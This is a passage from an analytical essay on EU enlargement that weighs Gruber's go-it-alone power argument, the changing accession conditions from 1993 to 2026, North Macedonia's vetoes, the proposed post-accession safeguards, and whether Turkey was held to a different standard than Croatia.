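Cebeci draws on 24 Commission papers on Turkey, three official Turkish documents, and many statements and press reports. She acknowledges that Foucault devised the concept of counter-conduct for individuals and populations rather than governments, and that what counts as counter-conduct depends largely on the analyst's interpretation. If both obedience and defiance can count as resistance, nothing a government does can prove the theory wrong.

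We would expect governments that complied only on the surface to drop their reforms once the EU has granted the reward or can no longer credibly promise it. Turkey's reforms did stall after 2007, but by then France and Cyprus were blocking negotiating chapters and European leaders were openly objecting to Turkish membership. A government that had sincerely wanted the reforms might also have given up.

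### Gruber's argument

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains exactly how a country can choose freely and still lose, which none of these accounts does. Moravcsik and Vachudova compare joining with being left behind as others move forward, the consequences of which they say could be catastrophic. Gruber compares joining with the situation before the others moved forward. He attributes the loss to the founders' "go-it-alone power". The founders of a club would benefit from it even if other countries stayed out, so they can create it without anyone else's agreement. Once it exists, the other countries can no longer choose the earlier situation, which they preferred.

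In an invented example, a country's position is worth 0 before its neighbours form a trading club. If it stays outside, its exporters lose customers to rivals inside the club, and investors move away.

| Case | Before the club | Stays outside | Joins on the club's terms | What it does | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly exclusion | 0 | −5 | −2 | Joins | 2 worse |
| Cheap exclusion | 0 | −1 | −2 | Refuses | 1 worse |
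| Costly exclusion, good terms | 0 | −5 | +3 | Joins | 3 better |

In the case of costly exclusion, the country joins without anyone having to threaten it, because −2 is better than −5. The club can truthfully say that joining left the country 3 points better off than staying out, but it is equally true that the country is 2 points worse off than if the club did not exist.

If the country would lose only 1 by staying outside, it refuses, but it still ends up worse off than before because refusing doesn't bring the old situation back. If the terms are good, it joins, just as it did when they were bad. An observer who saw only the application, the signed treaty and the referendum result could not tell the good deal from the bad one.

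The founders' payoffs matter too. Suppose they gain 4 without the country and 6 with it. If it refuses, they gain 2 less but still go ahead. If they would instead lose 1 without it, they have no reason to start, and the country keeps its original 0 by refusing. Go-it-alone power therefore exists only over countries that the club can do without, so a rival strong enough to build the same thing itself would face a different choice.

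Acceptance also reveals little about whether the terms are fair. If staying out is worth −5 to a country, it would accept terms worth −4 as readily as terms worth −2.

Gruber applied the argument to Europe's monetary union and to NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power reasoning suggests they would not, but disputes his explanation of why such institutions have grown in number and strength.

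The evidence on enlargement is mixed. Austria, Sweden and Finland seem the closest match. Moravcsik and Vachudova, who are hardly critics of the EU, write that enlargement "imposed" full membership on these countries, which had first sought better market access with a lighter commitment. Exclusion was also costly in the east, where foreign investment went mostly to countries on track to join.

But those countries were leaving a failed economic system, and a rich neighbour willing to open its market probably improved their position. The forecast gains of €23–50 billion can't settle this, because they compare enlargement with no enlargement in a world where the EU already exists. In the table, that comparison favours joining whether the terms are good or bad.

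### Applying, declining, leaving and voting

Defenders of the EU's terms point out that no country has to apply. This answers the charge that the EU forces membership on countries, and even Kovács and Kabachnik accept that there was no coercion or military aggression. It does not answer Gruber's argument, since the country that ends up at −2 also applies. Nor does it answer complaints about moving goalposts or double standards, because a government that asks to join on the published terms has not agreed to different ones later, or to harsher treatment than its neighbour.

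Kiossev's followers could say that western influence produced the wish to join, but that is very hard to test and gives little weight to what voters say they want. Obad's observation about Croatia is more useful. She writes that the governing and opposition parties, business leaders and columnists agreed so completely on membership that many questions about it had become inappropriate. Consent is weaker when there has been little debate. Croatians did approve accession in a January 2012 referendum, though fewer than half of them turned out.

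Like Norway, Switzerland and Iceland have declined to join. Switzerland applied in 1992 and withdrew its application in 2016 without ever opening talks, and Iceland applied in 2009 and froze its talks in 2013. These cases refute the claim that no European country has a real choice. But all three countries were rich and had other ways into much of the single market, so they resemble the country that loses little by being excluded. Their refusals are weak evidence about whether Bulgaria could have borne the consequences of refusing in 1999.

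Georgia is a harder case, because it is poor and its government stepped back from accession anyway. But a government's interests can differ from its country's. EU conditions on courts and corruption threaten the people in power more than anyone else, and large crowds in Tbilisi protested against the decision. The government of a poor country can therefore refuse, but it is still unclear how much the refusal will harm everyone else.

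Members may also leave under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since December 2009, as the United Kingdom did in January 2020. This right is a good answer to the charge that entrants fall under permanent rule from outside, and it sets the EU well apart from most empires. The ten entrants of 2004, however, had no such article when they joined. Gruber's reasoning also limits the right's value. A member that leaves does not regain the position it had before the club existed, because the club carries on without it, so even a member that lost by joining may sensibly stay.

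Entrants also help to write later law, which is the best answer to the complaint that the relationship is one-sided. Moravcsik and Vachudova argue that membership effectively reverses the balance of power. Treaty changes need unanimity, and richer members usually want them more, so poorer members can ask for something in return. Britain benefited from this in 1975, two years after it joined, when its new government called a referendum on staying in. The French and German governments feared that voters would say no, so they set up a regional fund that sent Britain substantial sums. Helmut Schmidt, then Germany's chancellor, called the policy a bribe in swimming trunks labelled "regional policy". Greece, Spain, Portugal and Ireland later won larger transfers in a similar way, some by threatening to block new treaties.

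Moravcsik and Vachudova expected the eastern members to do the same, although their votes came too late to help with farm payments. More seriously, the argument applies only to countries that get in. A candidate that has spent 20 years adopting EU law and is still waiting has accepted rules that it may never help to write. Turkey and North Macedonia, which complain most about vetoes and new demands, still have no vote.

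### Whether "imposed" is the right word

Philosophers often separate threats from offers by asking what happens to someone who refuses. A robber's victim who refuses ends up worse off than if the robber had never appeared, so the robber has made a threat. A patient who refuses a surgeon's price is no worse off than if the surgeon had never appeared, even if the illness is fatal, so the surgeon may be charging far too much but has not coerced the patient.

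On this test, the EU withholds a benefit when it declines to admit a country. It is harder to say why staying outside is so bad, but part of the reason often has nothing to do with the EU. In *The Anti-Imperialism of the Center*, Laczó objects that a recent critique of the EU's imperial past overlooks Russian imperialism. Fear of Russia is one reason membership looks so valuable from Kyiv or Chișinău. The EU's members did not create that danger, but it strengthens their bargaining position.

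Part of the disadvantage of staying outside the EU comes from European integration itself, as in Gruber's argument. Firms inside the single market gain an advantage over firms outside it, whether or not anyone intended this. The members may owe their neighbours some consideration for this, but countries don't normally need a neighbour's permission to form a union. It would be different if the EU deliberately made life outside worse to get a country to sign. The closest examples in Grabbe are the unused suspension clause and a cut in aid to Poland in 1998, after it failed to meet conditions. Poland had no prior claim to that money, so the cut is at most a weak example of coercion.

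Some scholars use the word "coercion" more broadly. Cebeci quotes the international relations theorist Barry Buzan, who sees a less militarised form of coercion in the conditions that the EU, NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank set. Conditions attached to a benefit do put pressure on a country that badly needs it. But if every such condition counts as coercion, the word no longer distinguishes a hard bargain from a threat, which is the distinction that candidates and the EU are arguing about.

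Terms can be unfair without being coercive. Eurozine's *EU enlargement* explains that the EU has few institutions of its own and depends on those of its members to apply its law. The EU therefore has good reason to inspect a candidate's courts and administration, and any entrant would want the same assurance about the other members. The cap on funds and the delayed access to jobs have no such justification, and were included because existing members wanted them and were strong enough to get them.

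The EU did not force countries to sign, so "imposed" is accurate only in the sense that one side wrote the terms and the other had to accept or refuse them as written. "Take it or leave it" would describe most accession terms better.

Adding conditions after a country has begun its reforms is a different matter. Suppose the reforms take 2 units of effort and membership is worth 3 to the country, so it starts work. Once it has spent the 2, the EU adds a condition that takes another 2. The country carries on, because membership is still worth more than the remaining effort. In total it spends 4 units on something worth 3, a deal it would have turned down at the start, although it chose freely at each step. If the EU had promised the original terms, the new condition takes away something the country was entitled to, which comes much closer to a threat than a fixed rulebook does. Whether the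 EU has actually done this depends on what it promised each candidate and which later demands were new.

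## Have the conditions changed along the way? Entry terms compared from 1993 to 2026

EU leaders have twice promised membership to a whole group of countries. At Copenhagen in June 1993 they declared that the associated countries of central and eastern Europe would join once they could meet the conditions and obligations. At Thessaloniki in June 2003 they told the countries of the western Balkans that their future lay within the Union and that the speed of their progress was in their own hands. The leaders did not set a date or promise to keep the conditions unchanged on either occasion, so adding a condition later does not automatically break a promise. The statement about speed is easier to test, because it is false whenever a candidate does what the EU asks and one member government still blocks it.

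### From promises to proof

Since the EU wrote down the Copenhagen criteria, it has mostly changed how candidates must prove that they meet them, as the table shows.

| Year | First countries affected | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | Central and eastern Europe | Written political, economic and administrative criteria | New demand |
| 1997–99 | Western Balkans | Cooperation with the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, return of refugees, cooperation with neighbours | New demand for one region |
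| 2005 | Croatia, Turkey | Benchmarks for chapters, and a separate chapter on courts and fundamental rights | Stricter proof |
| 2012 | Montenegro | Chapters on courts and corruption open early and close last, with interim benchmarks | Stricter proof |
| 2020 | Albania, North Macedonia | Six clusters, and easier ways to halt talks or reopen chapters | Stricter enforcement |
| 2026 (proposed) | Montenegro | Possible loss of votes after joining, and a promise not to block later applicants | New demand |

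In the 1998 to 2002 talks, the EU often closed a chapter once the candidate had promised to pass the necessary laws by a certain date. From Croatia onwards, it wanted results before closing a chapter. In the chapter on courts, for instance, Croatia had to show a record of pursuing high-level corruption, and its prosecutors opened a case against Ivo Sanader, prime minister until 2009, while that chapter was still under negotiation.

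The EU had a good reason to become stricter. The Commission kept monitoring judicial reform in Bulgaria and Romania until September 2023, more than 16 years after they joined, according to Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă* (2026), a Romanian news report. The 1993 criteria already required honest courts, so a candidate that had intended to meet that requirement had little to complain about when the EU started checking.

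Most of these changes also came between one group of applicants and the next. Croatia and Montenegro both began their talks under the stricter rules of the day, so the method did not change soon after either had started. Montenegro and Serbia moved to the 2020 method partway through their talks, but both governments agreed to it.

Each group has nevertheless needed longer to finish its talks than the one before. Austria, Finland and Sweden took 13 months. Poland and the five other countries that started in March 1998 took four years and nine months, and Croatia took five years and nine months. Montenegro has been negotiating since June 2012.

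Stricter rules are only one possible cause of the longer talks. The three countries that joined in 1995 were rich and already applied much of the single market's law. Slovakia, Latvia, Lithuania and Malta started almost two years after Poland and finished on the same day, under the same rules, so the length of talks depends partly on when the members want to conclude them. Slovenia also held up several of Croatia's chapters for most of 2009 over a border dispute.

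Montenegro closed three chapters in its first 12 years of talks. In June 2024 the member states agreed that it had met the interim benchmarks on courts and corruption, and it has closed 22 more chapters since, for a total of 25 out of 33, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). The interim benchmarks evidently held up the other chapters, as the EU intended.

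But part of the delay came from Montenegro itself, where parties in parliament could not agree for years on appointments to top judicial posts. A new government took office in October 2023, and by then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the members keener on enlargement. Because so much changed at about the same time, Montenegro's case alone can't show how much the stricter rules added to the delay.

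### Foreign policy as a test

EU members have been obliged to follow the common foreign policy since the Maastricht Treaty took effect in November 1993, so the demand that candidates follow it is not new, but the EU now gives it much more weight. In early 2003 most of the countries about to join publicly backed the United States over Iraq, against France and Germany. Jacques Chirac, the French president, told them they had missed a good opportunity to keep quiet, and two months later he welcomed ten of them at the signing of the accession treaty. The members disagreed about Iraq, so the candidates had no common position to break. Even so, it's hard to imagine a candidate today opposing France and Germany over a war so soon before signing its accession treaty without serious trouble.

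Russia's war in Ukraine explains the difference. It turned enlargement "from a technocratic queue into a security instrument", according to Anghel's *Enlargement* (2026). The EU increasingly ties progress to alignment with its foreign policy and democratic standards, and plans to do the same with the benefits it offers before membership, according to Euronews' *EU tying enlargement to strategic alignment* (2026). Serbia, Georgia and Turkey score lowest on alignment, and Serbia has refused to join the EU's sanctions on Russia.

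A European Parliament committee has defended the emphasis by pointing out that democracy is declining most in the candidates that align least with the EU's foreign policy. It adds that the same is true of candidates whose accession has stalled. That weakens its defence, because a government that no longer expects to join has little reason to accept the losses from sanctioning a trading partner, and perhaps little reason to keep up its other reforms.

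The demand is also one-sided, because candidates have to follow positions that any member can block. Hungary, under former prime minister Viktor Orbán, blocked the EU's 20th package of sanctions on Russia and €90 billion in aid for Ukraine, according to Prm.ua's *To avoid another Hungary, EU plans safeguards in accession treaty*.

### North Macedonia

North Macedonia's case is the best evidence that the conditions have changed. The country has aligned fully with the EU's foreign policy and has gained little from it.

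The first dispute was about the country's name. Greece has a region called Macedonia, and when Yugoslavia's southernmost republic became independent under that name in 1991, Greek governments saw the name as a claim on their territory and history. In an interim accord signed in 1995, Greece agreed not to object if its neighbour joined international organisations under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". The country became an EU candidate in December 2005. From October 2009 the Commission recommended opening accession talks, but Greece prevented it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken the accord by blocking the country's invitation to NATO in 2008, but the ruling did not affect the EU accession process.

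Zoran Zaev's new government in Skopje settled the matter in the Prespa agreement of June 2018, under which the country would become North Macedonia and amend its constitution. That month EU ministers set out a path towards opening talks in June 2019. The government then held a referendum asking voters whether they supported EU and NATO membership by accepting the agreement with Greece. More than 90% of those who voted said yes, but turnout was only about 37% because opponents had called for a boycott. Parliament passed the amendments in January 2019 with 81 of its 120 votes, one more than it needed.

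In June 2019 the ministers postponed the decision on opening talks, and in October President Emmanuel Macron of France refused to approve talks with either North Macedonia or Albania. He objected mainly to the accession process, which he thought was too bureaucratic and too hard to reverse, and he wanted the Union to reform itself before admitting anyone. The Commission proposed the clusters and the easier reversal of 2020 largely in response to him. North Macedonia had met the condition that had held it up for a decade, but it had to wait while the members rewrote the method.

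The Council agreed to open talks with North Macedonia in March 2020, but in November Bulgaria blocked the negotiating framework. It wanted North Macedonia to acknowledge that the Macedonian language and much of the country's history had Bulgarian roots. The French presidency of the Council brokered a compromise in June 2022. Bulgaria lifted its veto, and North Macedonia agreed to add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. The first conference took place that July, but the first cluster of negotiating chapters can't open until North Macedonia's parliament passes the amendment.

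Parliament had accepted the compromise on 16 July 2022 with 68 votes, but an amendment needs 80. The party that opposed the deal won the May 2024 election. Its leader, Hristijan Mickoski, is now prime minister and has offered to pass an amendment that would take effect only when the country joins. The EU has held to the 2022 terms. Meanwhile, the member states separated Albania's application from North Macedonia's. Albania, which had applied five years after North Macedonia, opened its first cluster in October 2024 and is now one of the four countries with a Commission timetable for finishing the talks.

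Whether this counts as changing the conditions depends on the demand. The dispute with Greece and Greece's power to veto were both known in 2005, though Greece had promised not to use the provisional name as a reason to object. The constitutional amendment is harder to defend as an old condition. The 1993 criteria include the protection of minorities, but no EU law obliges a state to list its minorities in its constitution, and about 3,500 of some 1.8 million people declared themselves Bulgarian in the 2021 census. Bulgaria itself does not recognise a Macedonian minority, and the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against it for its treatment of Macedonian associations.

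The EU can reply that North Macedonia's parliament accepted the amendment, that candidates in the region have always had to maintain good relations with their neighbours, and that the country had signed a friendship treaty with Bulgaria in 2017. It can add that the name change brought NATO membership in March 2020. These are fair points, but parliament accepted the second compromise only after it had agreed to the name change, which it could not take back. A government that had known in 2018 about the second amendment might have struggled to find 81 votes for the first.

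The demands for both amendments came from individual members that had a veto. The Commission never asked for either on its own account, and most member governments wanted the talks to start years earlier. Whoever made the demands, North Macedonia did not control the speed of its own progress.

Mickoski's fear of further demands is also reasonable, because no promise from the Commission would bind the member governments.

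### The proposals of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed limiting such vetoes in its communication "Preparing for a wider Union". According to The Brussels Times, it suggested that a qualified majority (55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population) should be enough to open clusters and take other intermediate steps. Mondaq (2026) counts the opening and closing of chapters among those steps. On that reading, the change would cover 39 of the 43 unanimous decisions that a candidate now faces.

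Ending unanimity would help North Macedonia less than it seems to. Bulgaria alone could no longer stop a cluster from opening, but all the members have now agreed a position that includes the amendment, and a majority could keep insisting on it. The members would also have to agree unanimously to give up unanimity, which is the least likely part of the package, according to Mondaq.

The same package contains new conditions for the countries that join. The safeguard clauses in earlier accession treaties covered the economy, the internal market and cooperation between courts, and applied for three years after accession, according to the Italian research centre CeSPI. The Commission wants the period to be "significantly extended", according to its press release, which Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes suspending voting rights of prospective EU members* quotes at length. (Mondaq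 puts the new period at three years too, which is hard to reconcile with an extension.)

The larger change is what the Commission calls an institutional safeguard. For up to 15 years after joining, a new member that seriously breached the EU's values or its duty of "sincere cooperation" could lose EU funds and, in the worst cases, its vote in the Council. The EU can already suspend a member's vote under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, but it has never done so. Article 7 requires a serious and persistent breach, and all the other members must agree that one exists.

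New members could also have to promise, for a limited time, not to block later applicants over bilateral disputes. Montenegro, which is likely to join first, could not delay Albania's entry during that time to extract a concession. The rule would stop a newcomer from doing what Greece and Bulgaria did to North Macedonia, but Greece and Bulgaria would keep their own vetoes on the final decisions.

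In return, the package would give candidates more benefits before they join. A country that had provisionally closed all its chapters could send non-voting observers to EU institutions, and candidates could enter parts of the single market as their reforms advanced. For Ukraine, whose farms worry Polish and Romanian producers, the Commission proposed to "significantly limit" farm support and market access for sensitive products. These terms would be harsher than those of 2004, when entrants received reduced payments but could sell freely in the single market. Kyiv has suggested that it will not accept restrictions on its access.

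### Fears of second-class membership

The candidates' first reaction, Euronews' *EU hopefuls fear new safeguard plans could create second-class members* (2026) reported the next day, was that the safeguards could create second-class members and become a means of political pressure. Spieker (2026) makes a similar case in a legal commentary, *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, describing the safeguard as an Article 7 procedure for latecomers with a much broader scope and much lower thresholds. Article 49 allows accession treaties to make the "adjustments" to the EU's founding treaties that a new member requires, and he doubts that the safeguard still qualifies as one. He also thinks it violates the equality of member states and the equality of citizens that underlies it.

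The fear of pressure has some basis in the duty of "sincere cooperation", which binds every member but is broadly worded. If a new member lawfully vetoed sanctions, other governments might argue that it had broken this duty. Whether it would then lose its vote depends heavily on how the clause works.

Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, had said earlier that there would be no first- and second-class countries, and spoke of guarantees "that will go unnoticed" by new members that fulfil their responsibilities, according to Eunews. The Commission offered a similar defence in October, calling the mechanism temporary, targeted and reversible and saying that a new member would have the same rights as the others once the period ended, according to Mediafax's *UE schimbă regulile pentru viitorii membri* (2026).

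This defence answers part of the objection, since a new member that behaves well would vote like any other from its first day. But the candidates' complaint is about what happens when a member behaves badly, or is accused of it, and a newcomer would then be far easier to punish than an old member for the same act.

EU leaders discussed the package on 15 October and decided very little. They "took note" of it and cut from their draft conclusions the aim of closing all of Montenegro's chapters by the end of the year, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación*. Deschide.md's *Consiliul European cere reforme pentru extinderea UE* reports that they also asked the Council to examine every part of the proposal. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign in the text of a change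 in approach to enlargement or to the Union's own reforms.

Governments moved faster on the safeguards. The Commission circulated draft legal texts in October, and by the third week of November the member states had broadly approved a common position prepared by Ireland, which held the Council's presidency. The Commission then cut the probation period from 15 years to ten, with a possible five-year extension, as Ireland had suggested. It also added monitoring after accession, at the request of Germany, France and the Netherlands.

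Seven governments friendly to the western Balkans, among them Austria, Italy and Croatia, questioned the need for the extra monitoring because the Commission already reports on the rule of law in every member state. They also objected to how the EU would trigger the safeguard, and that dispute was still open in late November. If Montenegro joined as the 28th member and the Commission proposed to suspend its vote, a single friendly government could prevent this under Article 7. Ireland's version of the safeguard requires a qualified majority in favour, so Montenegro would need the support of 13 of the other 27 governments, or of a smaller group representing more than 35% of the population. In the Commission's version, the suspension takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it, so Montenegro would need 15 governments representing 65% of the population.

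Montenegro has no say in which of these versions is chosen. According to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026), which the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg summarises, it can't submit a negotiating position on the safeguards and has to accept them or give up on membership. Montenegrin officials were unhappy but avoided open criticism because they feared it would slow the talks. A senior EU official told Euronews that safeguards had always been somewhat one-sided.

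The timing strengthens the complaint. Montenegro was in its 14th year of talks when the Commission announced in November 2025 that future treaties should contain stronger safeguards, according to EEAS's *2025 Enlargement Package shows progress towards EU membership for key enlargement partners* (2025). When a working group of the member states began drafting Montenegro's treaty in 2026, the political discussion of safeguards had not started, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council's ad hoc working group responsible for drafting Montenegro's accession treaty*. Moldova at least received a framework in 2024 that mentioned commitments not to block other candidates.

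According to Prm.ua, an EU representative told journalists that Montenegro's treaty "will determine future accession treaties". Montenegro has about 630,000 inhabitants, so the members are setting the precedent with the candidate least able to bargain. Ukraine might have obtained different terms if it had gone first.

### The lesson of Hungary

The EU's reply is that enlargement has to change because the world and the Union have changed. Kos made this argument in August 2026 and said the safeguards were meant to ensure "no more Viktor Orbáns", according to Euronews' *Kos sets out new path for EU enlargement* (2026). Hungary had joined in good standing in 2004. Orbán, who governed from 2010 until he lost power in 2026, weakened the courts and the press and repeatedly used his veto to obtain concessions from the other members. The Article 7 procedures against Hungary and Poland produced no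 sanctions, partly because each government could count on the other's vote. European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026) reports that France, Germany and the Netherlands now worry that other new members could change governments and block policies in the same way.

Article 7 has worked badly, which the EU could not have known in 1993 because the article did not yet exist. But the proposed safeguard, a ten-year probation, may not have solved the problem. Hungary joined on 1 May 2004, so its probation would have ended on 1 May 2014. Orbán's new constitution and his early changes to the courts fell within that period, but the European Parliament did not vote to start the Article 7 procedure until September 2018, more than four years after it. In Poland, the party that took control of the constitutional court came to power in November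 2015, 18 months after a ten-year probation would have ended. A 15-year period would have covered both the vote and the Polish party's rise to power, but it would have ended in 2019, before any of Hungary's vetoes over the war in Ukraine.

An earlier deadline might have made the other governments act sooner. The Commission took Hungary to court over several laws in 2011 and 2012, but few governments wanted a confrontation. The EU also left its suspension clause unused when Slovakia's government misbehaved in the 1990s. Under the Commission's preferred way of triggering the safeguard, reluctant governments could no longer block a penalty by doing nothing, because they would have to organise a majority to prevent it. This is a good argument for the Commission's version, but it is also why candidates worry about it.

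The Hungarian case also does not explain why the clause should apply only to newcomers. Hungary had long been a member when it did most of the things the Commission wants to prevent, and any present member could do them again. The practical explanation is that changing Article 7 for everyone requires the consent of every member, including any that might expect the change to be used against it, whereas an applicant needs the members' consent to join. The members can therefore get Montenegro to accept a clause that they could not all agree to apply to themselves. The same advantage let them restrict workers from the new member states in 2004.

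The EU also asks more of candidates than of itself. The Commission postponed its review of internal reforms in 2025, and an official said these ranked third in urgency, after defence and the budget, according to The New Union Post (2025). A year later, EU leaders welcomed work on Montenegro's treaty but left reducing their own vetoes for further study. Any change the EU has made because of Hungary has so far been mainly in what it demands of candidates.

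Some people in candidate countries still want the safeguards. The Belgrade think tank CEP says in *Towards a new generation of safeguard clauses* that it proposed them in 2023, in its model of staged accession, as "a silver bullet" against the argument that nobody can join until the Union has reformed itself. If members can discipline a newcomer after it joins, they have less reason to keep it out. Ten years of probation may well be better for Montenegro than another ten years of waiting. Clingendael's *Challenge accepted* (2026) also supports strong safeguards on the rule of law, but found little of the spirit of European integration in the paper on safeguards by Germany, France and the Benelux countries.

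CEP's argument holds only if the safeguards replace an obstacle. By late November, Montenegro faced the new clause, and every member government could still veto the treaty.

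## Has Turkey been held to a different standard? Comparisons with other candidates and with members

Montenegro can complain that the terms get stricter with each new candidate. Turkey's government makes a narrower charge, that the EU judges Turkey by a standard it applies to no other country. Turkey has the longest record of any candidate, so there is plenty of evidence to check this charge against.

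Turkey signed an association agreement with the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, in 1963 and applied for membership in 1987. The Commission replied in 1989 that Turkey was eligible but not ready. In December 1997 EU leaders accepted Bulgaria and ten other countries as candidates, all of which later joined, but left Turkey out. They made Turkey a candidate in Helsinki in December 1999, and membership talks opened on 3 October 2005.

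Turkey opened and provisionally closed the chapter on science and research in June 2006, and it has closed no other chapter since. That December the members froze eight chapters because Turkey would not let Cypriot ships and aircraft use its ports and airports. They also decided that no further chapter could close until Turkey let them in. By the end of 2013 Turkey had opened 14 of its 35 chapters. The table sorts all 35 using the timetable that two political scientists in Istanbul, Müftüler-Baç and Çiçek, compiled in *A Comparative Analysis of the European Union's Accession Negotiations* (2015).

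| Position at the end of 2013 | Chapters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 14 | Taxation, environment, regional policy |
| Frozen by all members over Cyprus | 8 | Free movement of goods, transport, customs union |
| Blocked by Cyprus alone | 6 | Energy, education and culture, courts and fundamental rights |
| Blocked by France alone | 3 | Economic and monetary policy, budget, institutions |
| Available if Turkey met the benchmarks | 3 | Public procurement, competition, social policy |
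| Leftover issues | 1 | |

So Turkey could not open 17 of the 21 remaining chapters, whatever reforms it made. It also had not met the opening benchmarks for the three it could still open, which required costly changes such as stricter control of state subsidies. Two more chapters opened in December 2015 and June 2016, bringing the total to 16. In June 2018 the Council concluded that the talks had effectively come to a standstill, and no chapter has opened or closed since.

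### The 2005 framework beside Croatia's

Some parts of Turkey's negotiating framework are especially controversial. The European Union called the talks "an open-ended process, the outcome of which cannot be guaranteed beforehand". If Turkey could not take on all the obligations of membership, the EU would anchor the country in European structures through "the strongest possible bond", which sounds like a plan for something short of membership.

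The framework also made the EU's own capacity to absorb Turkey a test. In 1993 EU leaders called absorption capacity "an important consideration". The 2005 text repeats those words, but a few lines later it refers to "this condition of membership", which the Commission would monitor and the Council would judge. The third part lets the EU consider "permanent safeguard clauses" on the movement of people, regional funds and farming. According to Agence Europe, the Commission explained that any member could use such a clause if it saw the need.

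Croatia is the obvious comparison, because its talks opened on the same day as Turkey's. Ministers had adopted its negotiating framework more than six months earlier, on 16 March, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Croatia* (2005). *EU Relations with Croatia in 2005* (2021), from IEMed, a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, reports that the framework also allowed for permanent safeguard clauses. As with Turkey, a qualified majority could suspend the talks if Croatia seriously and persistently breached democratic principles, according to the Croatian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The European Commission published its strategy paper*.

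Müftüler-Baç and Çiçek call the permanent safeguard unprecedented and describe Turkey's suspension clause as the first of its kind. They are right in comparison with Bulgaria but not with Croatia. EU leaders had agreed most of this wording in December 2004, including the phrase about open-ended talks, as a model for every later framework. *The EU's capacity to absorb Turkey*, published by the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, accurately describes Turkey's conditions as more restrictive than those for earlier entrants, but that comparison does not include Croatia.

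Some clauses applied only to Turkey. The Commission had to assess the EU's capacity to absorb Turkey using a paper it had written about Turkish membership. Turkey had to support a settlement in Cyprus and normalise its relations with the Cypriot government. Its talks also could not end until the members had agreed the EU budget for the period from 2014, because its entry might cost so much. Croatia, which had about 4.4 million people to Turkey's roughly 70 million, finished its talks in June 2011.

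The members argued over the Turkish text until the last hours. In September 2005, the Brussels newspaper European Voice (2005) reported that France wanted confirmation that the process was open-ended, and that Austria wanted the option of a "privileged partnership" that stopped short of membership. Agence Europe's *Accession negotiations launched* reports that Austria gave up that demand after more than 30 hours of talks in Luxembourg, in exchange for slightly tougher wording on absorption capacity.

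Austria also wanted membership talks to open with its neighbour Croatia. The Council had postponed them in March because the members couldn't agree that Croatia was cooperating fully with the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. On 3 October the tribunal's prosecutor reported that it was, although the most wanted Croatian suspect, General Ante Gotovina, was still at large. Talks with both Turkey and Croatia opened that night. Balkır and Aknur (2015), in *Different Trajectories yet the Same Substance*, call this "a classic case of trade-off bargaining between member states".

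Like Turkey, Croatia had to meet a political condition that was not part of the acquis, and this delayed its accession by more than six months. But Croatia could meet its condition alone, by finding and handing over suspects. Turkey cannot settle the Cyprus dispute without the agreement of the Greek Cypriots, and Turkish reforms could not change the EU's capacity to absorb a country of Turkey's size.

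### Cyprus

Turkey invaded northern Cyprus in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, and the island has been divided ever since. Only Turkey recognises the state that Turkish Cypriots later declared in the north. The internationally recognised government, which Greek Cypriots run, applied to join the EU on behalf of the whole island.

At the Helsinki summit that made Turkey a candidate, EU leaders decided that Cyprus could join without a settlement. In April 2004 both communities voted on a United Nations plan to reunite the island. About two-thirds of the Turkish Cypriots accepted it and about three-quarters of the Greek Cypriots rejected it. A week later Cyprus joined the EU, still divided. After the vote, EU ministers said they were determined to end the isolation of the Turkish Cypriots, and the Commission proposed lifting the restrictions on their trade, but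 Cyprus, by then a member, blocked the proposal.

In July 2005 Turkey signed a protocol extending its customs union with the EU to the ten new members, including Cyprus. It added a declaration that signing did not mean recognising the Cypriot government, and it kept its ports closed to Cypriot ships. Turkey says it will apply the protocol when the EU keeps its promise on trade with northern Cyprus.

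The EU has a good case on the protocol. Turkey signed it, the framework lists it as a requirement, and a customs union can't work if one party shuts out another's ships. The eight chapters that the members jointly froze all have some connection with trade or transport. Any member would also struggle to accept an entrant that doesn't recognise it.

Turkey's best reply is that neither Greece nor Cyprus had to resolve its disputes with Turkey before joining, as Saatçioğlu (2010) notes in *Unpacking the Compliance Puzzle*. Cyprus also went well beyond the protocol in December 2009, when it blocked six more chapters on its own. One of them was energy, where the Commission later found Turkey's laws at an advanced level of alignment.

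Cyprus's block on the chapters about courts and justice did the most damage, because it stopped the Commission from applying to Turkey its 2012 rule that talks should start with those subjects. In 2013 Burak Erdenir, a senior official in Turkey's EU ministry, complained that the EU criticised the country for lacking reforms but never gave it the benchmarks for them. It is doubtful that benchmarks would have made much difference, since the government's treatment of the courts soon became much worse. Still, the EU never tried the method it thought most effective on Turkey, which arguably needed it more than any other candidate.

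### The same chapter in two countries

Croatia and Turkey moved at about the same speed early in the process. European Sources Online's *Croatia*, reporting during the first year, described their first steps as "remarkably similar", as both governments were preparing the same chapters in the same order. Beatty (2007) reported for European Voice that by March 2007 Croatia had closed two chapters and Turkey one.

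Croatia and Turkey started accession negotiations on the same day, but only Croatia could proceed with the chapter on education and culture, one of the easiest because it contains little binding law. Croatia opened and closed it in December 2006. Turkey had met the requirements by that September, according to Müftüler-Baç and Çiçek, but France objected to opening the chapter and then Cyprus blocked it. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of enlargement offers.

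The following June the members opened six chapters for Croatia. At the same summit the Commission recommended opening three for Turkey, but France vetoed the one on economic and monetary policy. It argued that opening this chapter, like others it blocked, would prejudge the outcome by treating Turkey as a future member. Yet the members, including France, had agreed in the framework that accession was the shared objective. Nicolas Sarkozy, then the French president, said openly that he opposed Turkey's membership because of its geography. A government can hold that view, but it had nothing to do with whether Turkey met the conditions.

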